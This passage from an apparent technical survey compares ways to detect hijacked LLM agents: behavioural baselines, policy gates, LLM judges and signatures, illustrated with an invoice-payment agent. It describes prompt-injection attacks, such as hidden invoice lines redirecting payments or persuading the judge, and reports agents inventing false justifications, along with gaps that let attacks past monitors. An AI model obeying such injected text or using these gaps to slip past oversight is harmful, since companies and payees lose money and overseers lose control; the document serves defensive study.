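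The difficulty arose partly because quality began to decline at the first turn of a conversation, before any reference period could end. These streams measured conversation quality, and counts of tool calls may be steadier. Even so, thresholds that suit one model can evidently fail on the next. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents' runs, but to detect failures rather than intruders.

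### How quickly agents drift

To choose how quickly to update a baseline, a defender needs to know how quickly working agents drift. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but all 847 workflows in the study were simulated. Rath modelled teams of agents in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, using assumed behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models.

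The study uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline. It combines 12 measurements, including the choice and order of tools, agreement between agents and the rate of human intervention, into one stability score over rolling windows of 50 interactions. In the simulation, the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. Three countermeasures together, one of which gives agents examples from the baseline period, reduced simulated drift by 81.5%.

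These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they can't show how fast real agents drift. The median of 73 interactions is also suspiciously close to 70, the earliest point at which the method could work, since its 50-interaction window begins after the 20 baseline interactions. In the limitations section, Rath confusingly describes the simulated data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months. Marín and Chaudhary mention that Rath simulated the workflows, yet they cite the median under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". The 12 measurements are reasonable things to record, but the median is not a sound basis for an update schedule.

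### Comparing a tool server with its own past

A defender can also keep a baseline of the servers an agent uses. This helps against a "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until the agent's owner trusts it and then turns malicious. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, describe a system from February that includes such a check. (A classifier of tool-call sessions published in May, *MCPShield* (2026), has the same name but is a different system.)

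The February system first sends a new server invented requests to check whether its tools behave as described. It then runs real calls in a restricted environment and records the files, processes and network addresses they touch. Finally, it compares the server's recent behaviour with its older behaviour. The first five calls form the baseline, and after every three further calls a language model rates the drift from 1 to 5, with a default threshold of 4 for rejecting the server. Under the model's instructions, change alone is not malicious, and a high score requires behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. The check therefore combines a baseline with a judgment about what the tool should do.

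Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 16 rug-pull patterns, in which a server switched to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth calls. The system stopped an average of 79% to 98% of the attacks, depending on the language model. The comparison with older behaviour caught only 1% to 27% of all cases, but the earlier stages had already stopped most of the attacks. Of the cases that remained, it caught about 14% with GPT-4o-mini and 88% with DeepSeek V3.2. These percentages are rough because the test used so few patterns.

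The system also wrongly flagged between 2% and 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues don't break this figure down by stage, so the drift check may not be the cause. The drift check's small baseline is a clearer weakness, because a server that turns malicious on the fifth call has already added malicious behaviour to the baseline. The check also runs only after every third call, so the invoice agent could pay a thief before the next comparison.

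### Agents that never settle

The security company ARMO rejects the fifth premise for many agents. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, calls baselines for them a "category error". His argument concerns agents on Kubernetes, which runs software in disposable units called pods. Kubernetes creates and removes pods as demand changes, and replaces all of them at every release. A typical baseline tool, he writes, needs about 24 hours of observation, but a pod in a busy cluster may live for minutes or a few hours, so the tool never finishes building a baseline.

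Releases make this worse because developers keep changing the model, the prompt and the tools, and each change alters what is normal. In Ben Naim's example, a customer's ticket hijacks a support agent 12 minutes after its pod starts. The agent copies customer data to an outside address, but the alert gets a low priority because nine other new pods are also doing things for the first time.

ARMO sells an alternative that is itself a baseline. It attaches the behavioural profile to the Deployment, the standing definition from which Kubernetes creates the pods, so each new pod inherits weeks of history. Ben Naim says his company's product catches the hijack because no pod of that Deployment had ever read the customer table or contacted the address. In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, another ARMO article published nine days later, Hirschberg (2026) accepts that the failure of single-pod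 baselines is no reason to give up behavioural profiles.

Frequent releases are a harder problem than pods. If the invoice agent's developers release a new version every week and the defender starts a new baseline each time, each baseline covers about 300 of the 1,300 monthly sessions. By the $3/n$ rule, an action that never occurred in those 300 sessions could still occur in up to 1% of that version's normal sessions. With monthly releases, the limit is 0.23%. If the developers change an agent daily, a version-specific baseline would hardly be worth building, and the defender has to find something that persists from one version to the next.

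### What persists across releases

An agent's role, permissions and the classes of data it needs change less often than the way it works. After a model update, the invoice agent might look up each vendor twice or write longer emails, but it would still have no reason to read salary files. A baseline of data classes and destinations could therefore remain valid after an update that makes a baseline of call sequences obsolete. However, this coarser baseline would miss a payment to a thief's account.

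Hirschberg suggests testing whether a change in behaviour coincides with a recorded release or configuration change, whether the other kinds of behaviour stay the same, and whether computing resource use stays within its usual range. If an agent takes on a new access role two hours after an edit to its prompt, the timing fits, but editing a prompt doesn't normally require new access, so someone should investigate. An attack that arrives inside an official update would pass the first test, so only the other two could reveal it. ARMO gives no results for any of these tests.

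In a staged release, the company gives the new version a small share of the work while the old version handles the rest. Ben Naim counts this as a problem because two kinds of normal behaviour exist at once, but it is an advantage if every trace records the version. The two versions do the same kind of work on the same days, so a difference between them can't come from the season or from new suppliers. But 5% of the invoice agent's work is only 65 sessions a month, too few to reveal rare behaviour. Richard and colleagues list staged release as a way to gather evidence after deployment, but there seems to be no published test of whether it helps to distinguish compromised agents from updated ones.

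### Replaying known tasks

The defender can also give the old and new versions the same stored tasks, with simulated tools so that no supplier gets paid twice. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the difference,

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ chooses for task $x$, such as acting or asking a person. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, but it shows which tasks to inspect. The measure misses changes within one kind of outcome, so the invoice agent could pay a different account and still score zero. The defender should therefore compare the arguments of each call as well.

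Some differences occur by chance. In the 2023 comparison of GPT models, repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. At those rates, 200 stored invoices would produce about 6 to 14 differences without an update. The defender can run the old version twice to measure this chance variation, then compare it with the differences that appear after an update.

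*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar routine for industrial control systems: fix the model version, log it with every decision, and replay recorded faults at every update. Some test results also support replay. Kang and Hsu showed that identical tests can expose differences between models that the models' own claims conceal. In a rug-pull experiment with 16 tasks, *ProbeID*'s check of tools before use reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. Neither study tested whether replay keeps a security baseline accurate.

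Replay might find an attack that is already in the agent's memory, but it can't detect one that arrives in a future invoice. If someone has planted a note with a false bank account, the agent will pay a replayed invoice into that account only when the note is loaded. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly measures the effect of stored memories by checking whether a memory changes the agent's choice of tool, the arguments or the order of calls.

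### Approving a new normal

The last safeguard is to have software propose changes to the baseline and a person approve them. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that detects drift in an agent's persona, implements parts of this process. Users mark alerts as right or wrong, the software adapts its reference examples, and an automatic check compares the old and new sets before the change takes effect. The published thresholds come from 100 synthetic prompts, and the developers left a user study for later, so the design provides no evidence that reviewers would notice an attack among the proposed changes. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes a related safeguard, which blocks model updates that fail safety or performance checks until someone has reviewed them.

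European law may give some companies another reason to record these decisions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Its survey of uses suggests that an invoice agent would count as high-risk only if it also assessed creditworthiness.

Approval is most useful when the reviewer can check the change against an outside fact, as with a supplier's new bank account. If the software proposes raising the normal number of look-ups from 60 to 70 a day, the clerk can ask whether the company has taken on new suppliers. But if it proposes forty small changes after a model update and gives no reason except the update, she has little to check them against and will probably approve them all.

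## Checks that do not rely on past behaviour

A baseline goes out of date because it describes what an agent did in the past. A specification states what the agent may do, and a task-based judge compares the agent's actions with its task. Neither needs a record of past behaviour, and both can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, so baselining should be compared with them as well as with signatures.

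### From a written policy to a check on each call

A company can put its policy in the agent's system message, but the agent may not follow it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that turns a written policy into a gate between the agent and its tools. A person first lists conditions that ordinary code can test, such as "the recipient is unknown". The software then splits the policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause with a condition and the tools the clause concerns. The model does this five times, and the software keeps the matches that appear in most runs.

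One of the resulting rules for a banking agent blocks a payment unless the user has named the recipient or the recipient appears in the transaction history. The gate takes these facts only from the user's messages and fields in tool results, so if hidden text leads the agent to claim that the user approved a payment, the claim has no effect.

Rules that a language model extracts can be faulty. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the look-ups used to authenticate them. NOMOS finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. In a test without these checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could never have worked.

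A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues find such rules by replaying recorded sessions and counting how often each rule would have refused a call in a session that went well. One rule for a telecom agent would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A record of past behaviour is therefore useful for testing a specification, even if the company never builds a baseline from it.

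Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the policy in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets people prove statements about their programs. Let $c$ stand for the proposed call together with the current state of the company's data and the history of earlier events. LeanGuard uses three kinds of rule, permits $p$, requirements $r$ and forbids $f$, and decides as follows:

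$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r} r(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\;\wedge\;\text{no error}.$$

LeanGuard allows an action only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and every relevant test runs without an error. For the invoice agent, a permit could cover ledger entries for suppliers in the vendor register. A requirement could be that the agent has already looked up the supplier in the same session and that the account matches the register. A forbid could block mail to outside addresses. If the register is unavailable, the account test fails with an error and LeanGuard refuses the entry.

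The rule that the look-up must come first resembles a sequence baseline, but a person wrote it, so it applies from the first session. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) derives such ordering rules from company manuals. In its example, an agent must check the distance between two cities before it books any travel between them.

Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's decisions always match a separate mathematical definition of the policy language. The proof doesn't show that the policy is good or that people translated it correctly from English.

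### What the gates stop and what they cost

The table shows NOMOS's results in AgentDojo's four simulated environments, with Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, as the agent.

| Environment | Attacks that succeed, no gate | With gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
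| Team chat | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In banking, the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of 288 attacked sessions, and the gate refused every one of those calls. The gate, rather than the model's caution, therefore explains why no banking attack succeeded. Four of the five successful travel attacks only made the agent recommend something in its answer, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

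AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, with some knowledge of the attackers' goals. They also revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected harmless tasks. The company that developed NOMOS hasn't released the code, which makes the results hard to check.

How much the gate disrupts harmless work depends on where the agent finds the target of its action. In team chat, a user may ask the agent to open a link that a colleague has posted. The gate cannot distinguish this from an attack, because in both cases the user never named the address. The drop in harmless work completed in banking is small enough to be chance, but one of its causes applies directly to the invoice agent. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in that bill, the gate refuses the payment. An agent that takes account numbers from a vendor register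 avoids most of these refusals, though somebody still has to enter each new supplier.

LeanGuard interfered more with harmless tasks, because Sankar and colleagues tested it with permission to read but not to write. They used DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in several industries, and five models from the Qwen family. Attacks in the user's own message succeeded in 57.9% of cases without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. For indirect prompt injection, the figures were 22.3% and 3.8%. But the agents completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks with LeanGuard, down from 53.1%, since many of these tasks require changing something. Telecom tasks rarely do, and completion there stayed at about 75%.

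### Permitted actions with the wrong purpose

A specification can't flag an action it allows. In eight of the 288 attacked banking sessions, the agent made a payment the injection had ordered, but to someone already in the transaction history, and the gate let it through. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 sessions. Those payments came to $41,250, including four instalments of $10,000 in a session where the user had only asked a question. The benchmark counts none of these as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker.

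The transaction history in this rule is a small baseline, since an account becomes acceptable once it has appeared there. Like other baselines, it can be manipulated. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could become a known counterparty by sending the victim an unrequested payment.

False reasons cause a similar problem. Anand and colleagues found that when a travel policy allows business class only for urgent trips, agents often invent an urgent reason. A rule that accepts the agent's word would allow the booking. MENTOR requires the session's record to establish the reason, but a forged email in that record could supply a false one.

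*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each user request into a narrow permission, with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration. The system then checks the effects of each call against that permission. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons and reduced normal performance by at most three percentage points. The paper's proofs cover a stricter version than the one tested.

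This works well when the request is specific. If a user asks for 50 euros to go to a named friend, an instalment of $10,000 exceeds the permission. But Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, another system that writes a policy for each request, and 5.6% of banking attacks still succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successes came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. The invoice agent has only a standing instruction to process invoices, rather than a request for each document, which gives such a system little detail from which to write a policy.

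### A judge in two stages

A task-based judge can consider purpose directly. Uber's ADR Detector, which analyses traces from the company's sensor, uses two language models so that the more expensive one doesn't have to read everything. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o read every session and looked for signs such as injected phrases, requests for credentials and risky combinations of harmless steps. It could dismiss only sessions that were clearly harmless.

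Claude Sonnet 4 examined the rest. In each case, it chose whether to consult a tool's source code, descriptions of known attacks or the company's security policies. The source code would show, for example, that a tool called "format report" also uploads files. The detector therefore uses known attacks and written rules as well as the task.

Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench to test the detector. It contains 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless, with an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. The table compares the ADR Detector with three other systems.

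| Detector | Attacks found, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| ADR Detector | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

ALRPHFS compares behaviour with learned attack patterns, GuardAgent checks it against security policies, and LlamaFirewall, as tested, classifies prompts. None of them uses a baseline of the agent's own behaviour. The ADR Detector's lead may also be partly due to the benchmark, which its developers wrote.

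The detector found all nine attacks that bypass security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of five that abuse permissions the agent already has. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but they most resemble a fraudulent payment through the usual ledger, so the low score suggests the detector might miss such a payment by the invoice agent.

The first stage also discarded some real attacks. When Li and colleagues sent every task straight to Claude, recall rose from 67% to about 80%, with two false alarms. Removing the source code cut recall to 57%. Removing the policies made almost no difference, which Li and colleagues attribute to the attacks being obvious enough for a judge to recognise without a written rule.

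### What zero false alarms in 260 tasks allows

The $3/n$ rule for actions that an agent has never taken also applies to false alarms. If the tasks are independent, zero false alarms in 260 harmless tasks puts the true false-positive rate below about $3/260$, or 1.15%, with 95% confidence. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked and recall is 67%, only about 5.5% of alarms would be correct at a rate of 1.15%. ADR-Bench can't distinguish this case from a true rate of zero, at which every alarm would be correct. To show with the same confidence that at least half the alarms would be correct, the detector would need about 4,500 harmless tasks without a false alarm.

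Other results suggest the true rate of false alarms isn't zero. In AgentDojo, the same detector found all 38 attacks but flagged three of 55 harmless tasks, or 5.5%. At Uber, analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false, many of them from long sessions on large codebases. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers. The remaining 34% were mainly exposed credentials. These are far more common at Uber than hijacks, so the shares are a poor guide to how often an alarm about a hijack would be right.

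Snowflake, a cloud data company, runs a similar two-stage judge on about 18,000 internal agent sessions a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. In a trial on about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineers, the judge flagged three people. One case was real. An agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. In a second trial, with security testers, the judge at first found risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts once it accounted for what they had permission to test. Snowflake does not report the judge's recall, and it plans to sell the product.

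### Cost, delay and hostile text

On average, the ADR Detector costs $0.024 and takes 18.5 seconds per task. Checking the invoice agent's 1,300 sessions a month would cost about $31 at that price, and probably less because its sessions are short. Uber would pay about $4,800 a day for its 200,000 daily sessions.

An 18.5-second delay doesn't matter for an invoice due in 30 days, but it matters more to a programmer if the judge has to approve every call. Yu and colleagues built a judge to approve each action that would change data, and simulated customer service sessions took 74% longer with it than with their gate, which needs about three millionths of a second per decision.

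Judges also make mistakes about plain facts. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 calls that a rule-based checker had classified. The two disagreed on 77, and the transcripts showed that Claude was wrong on 30 of these. In four cases it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, and the checker was clearly wrong on only three.

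Another weakness is that the judge may read the same hostile text as the agent. An invoice could contain a second hidden line saying that the accounts department has approved the new bank account and that reviewers should treat the change as routine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to influence either stage. Their countermeasures are fixed prompts and model versions, with tests before every update. These protect more against accidental changes than against an attacker who writes text to influence the judge.

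Withholding tool results from the judge, as the tested version of AlignmentCheck does, removes much of this exposure, but the judge then can't see that the account number came from a hidden line. A compromise is to give the judge the user's request, the tool calls and selected fields from trusted sources such as the vendor register, and to mark everything else as unverified. This still relies on the judge to treat marked text as evidence, not as instructions.

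### The four methods compared

| | Signature | Baseline | Specification | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs beforehand | An example of the attack | Past sessions with few or no attacks | A policy, and people to check the rules | A clear task and a capable model |
| Catches | Repeats of known attacks | Departures from the agent's habits | Forbidden actions, whatever caused them | Actions that don't serve the task |
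| Misses | New or reworded attacks | Harm that looks like ordinary work | Permitted actions with the wrong purpose | Harm that seems to fit the task, and text that deceives the judge |
| Explains an alarm by | The matching entry | How rare the action was before | The rule and the policy sentence behind it | A written reason, which may be wrong |
| Goes out of date when | Attackers change their text or tools | The agent or its work changes | The policy or the tools change | The judge's own model or prompt changes |

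Of the four, specifications transfer best to a new agent model. The three banking rules that worked for Gemma also cut attack success with Llama from 44.1% to zero without any edits. A judge's performance depends more on the model it runs on. Yu and colleagues' airline agent solved 38% of its tasks in all five attempts with one judge model, but only 16% with a local model as the judge.

Explanations based on a specification are also the easiest to act on. A clerk who reads "this account is not in the vendor register" knows what to check, whereas an alert from a baseline shows only that the agent has never paid this account before, and she has to work out why that matters.

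### The invoice agent behind all four checks

Suppose a company protects the invoice agent with all four methods. The paper supplier's invoice arrives with a hidden line that tells the agent to pay into a new bank account, whose details it includes.

Before the model reads the invoice, signature-based software compares the text and any account numbers with lists of known frauds. If it finds a match, it quarantines the invoice. Here the attacker has written new text and opened a new account, so nothing matches.

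Before each tool call, a gate checks the call against the specification and can block it or ask a person. When the agent tries to post an entry with the new account number, the gate refuses because the rule requires the account to be in the vendor register. The software then asks the clerk, since a new bank account may be genuine. If the hidden line had sent the agent to the salary files, the gate would have refused without asking anyone.

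The clerk must see the question on a screen that the agent doesn't control, or the hidden line could lead the agent to write a misleading question. The screen shows both account numbers, and she calls the supplier on the phone number already on file. Her answer should apply only to this change. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact action and its arguments and accepts it only once, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment.

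When a check refuses an action, it can return the reason so that the agent can correct an honest mistake. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, telling agents which rule they had broken raised the share of refused actions that they later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Anand and colleagues found that agents without such guidance may keep trying blocked calls. But a hijacked agent may use the same guidance to find a harmful action that the rules permit. Several refusals in one session are therefore a reason to limit the agent instead of giving it more guidance.

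The baseline checks each call that the specification allows, and the software reduces the agent's access if a call is unusual. For example, the gate would allow the entry if the hidden line instead redirected the payment to a dishonest supplier already in the register. A baseline might flag that this supplier has never received a payment for paper or has never sent two bills in one week. That isn't strong enough evidence to accuse anyone, but the software can save the agent's ledger entries and mail as drafts while letting it go on reading invoices and looking up vendors. LeanGuard's read-only test shows how much work this restriction prevents, so somebody has to review the drafts the same day.

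Before any payment leaves, the judge compares the supplier named at the top of the invoice with the one in the agent's draft payment. If they differ, an analyst investigates by looking for the hidden line, searching other invoices for it and checking whether the agent saved anything from the session in its memory. If the analyst confirms the fraud, they add the line's wording and the account to the list of signatures. If the judge finds nothing wrong and the baseline's alarm has an innocent explanation, the draft payments go out.

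Signatures and rules run first because they take almost no time, and a signature match or rule breach usually makes the right response clear. The baseline comes next because it is also fast but leaves more doubt, and the judge runs last because it is slow.

At this volume, the judge should read every session, not only those the baseline flags. Filtering by the baseline would save less than $31 a month, and the judge would never see any fraud that looks ordinary. Uber might need such a filter at 200,000 sessions a day, but the ADR Detector's first stage shows that a filter can reduce recall.

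None of the four checks would stop the fraud if the attacker's account were already in the vendor register under the paper supplier's name. Only calling the supplier when the register changed could have prevented it.

### What a baseline adds to the other three

The published tests of ADR, NOMOS, LeanGuard and PACE don't measure how much a baseline would add, because none of these systems scores an agent against its own past sessions. Li and colleagues removed parts of their detector one at a time, but none of those parts was a baseline. Agent-Sentry combines learned patterns with a language model, but its published figures are for the whole system.

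A suitable test would run the other three checks on the same sessions with and without a baseline, then count the hijacks that only the baseline caught and the false alarms that only it raised. The harmless sessions would have to come from one agent's real work, since unrelated tasks have no normal pattern to build a baseline from.

Testing the baseline alongside the other checks could give a very different result from testing it alone. Suppose one session in 1,000 is hijacked, and the baseline has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If it were the only check, about 44% of its alarms would be right. If the other checks already stopped nine hijacks in ten, they would miss a hijack in only one session in 10,000, and about 7% of the baseline's remaining alarms would be right.

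Even 7% is probably optimistic, because a hijack that gets past a specification and a judge is likely to get past a baseline as well. Testing this would produce few false alarms for the invoice agent, but about 200 a day at Uber's volume.
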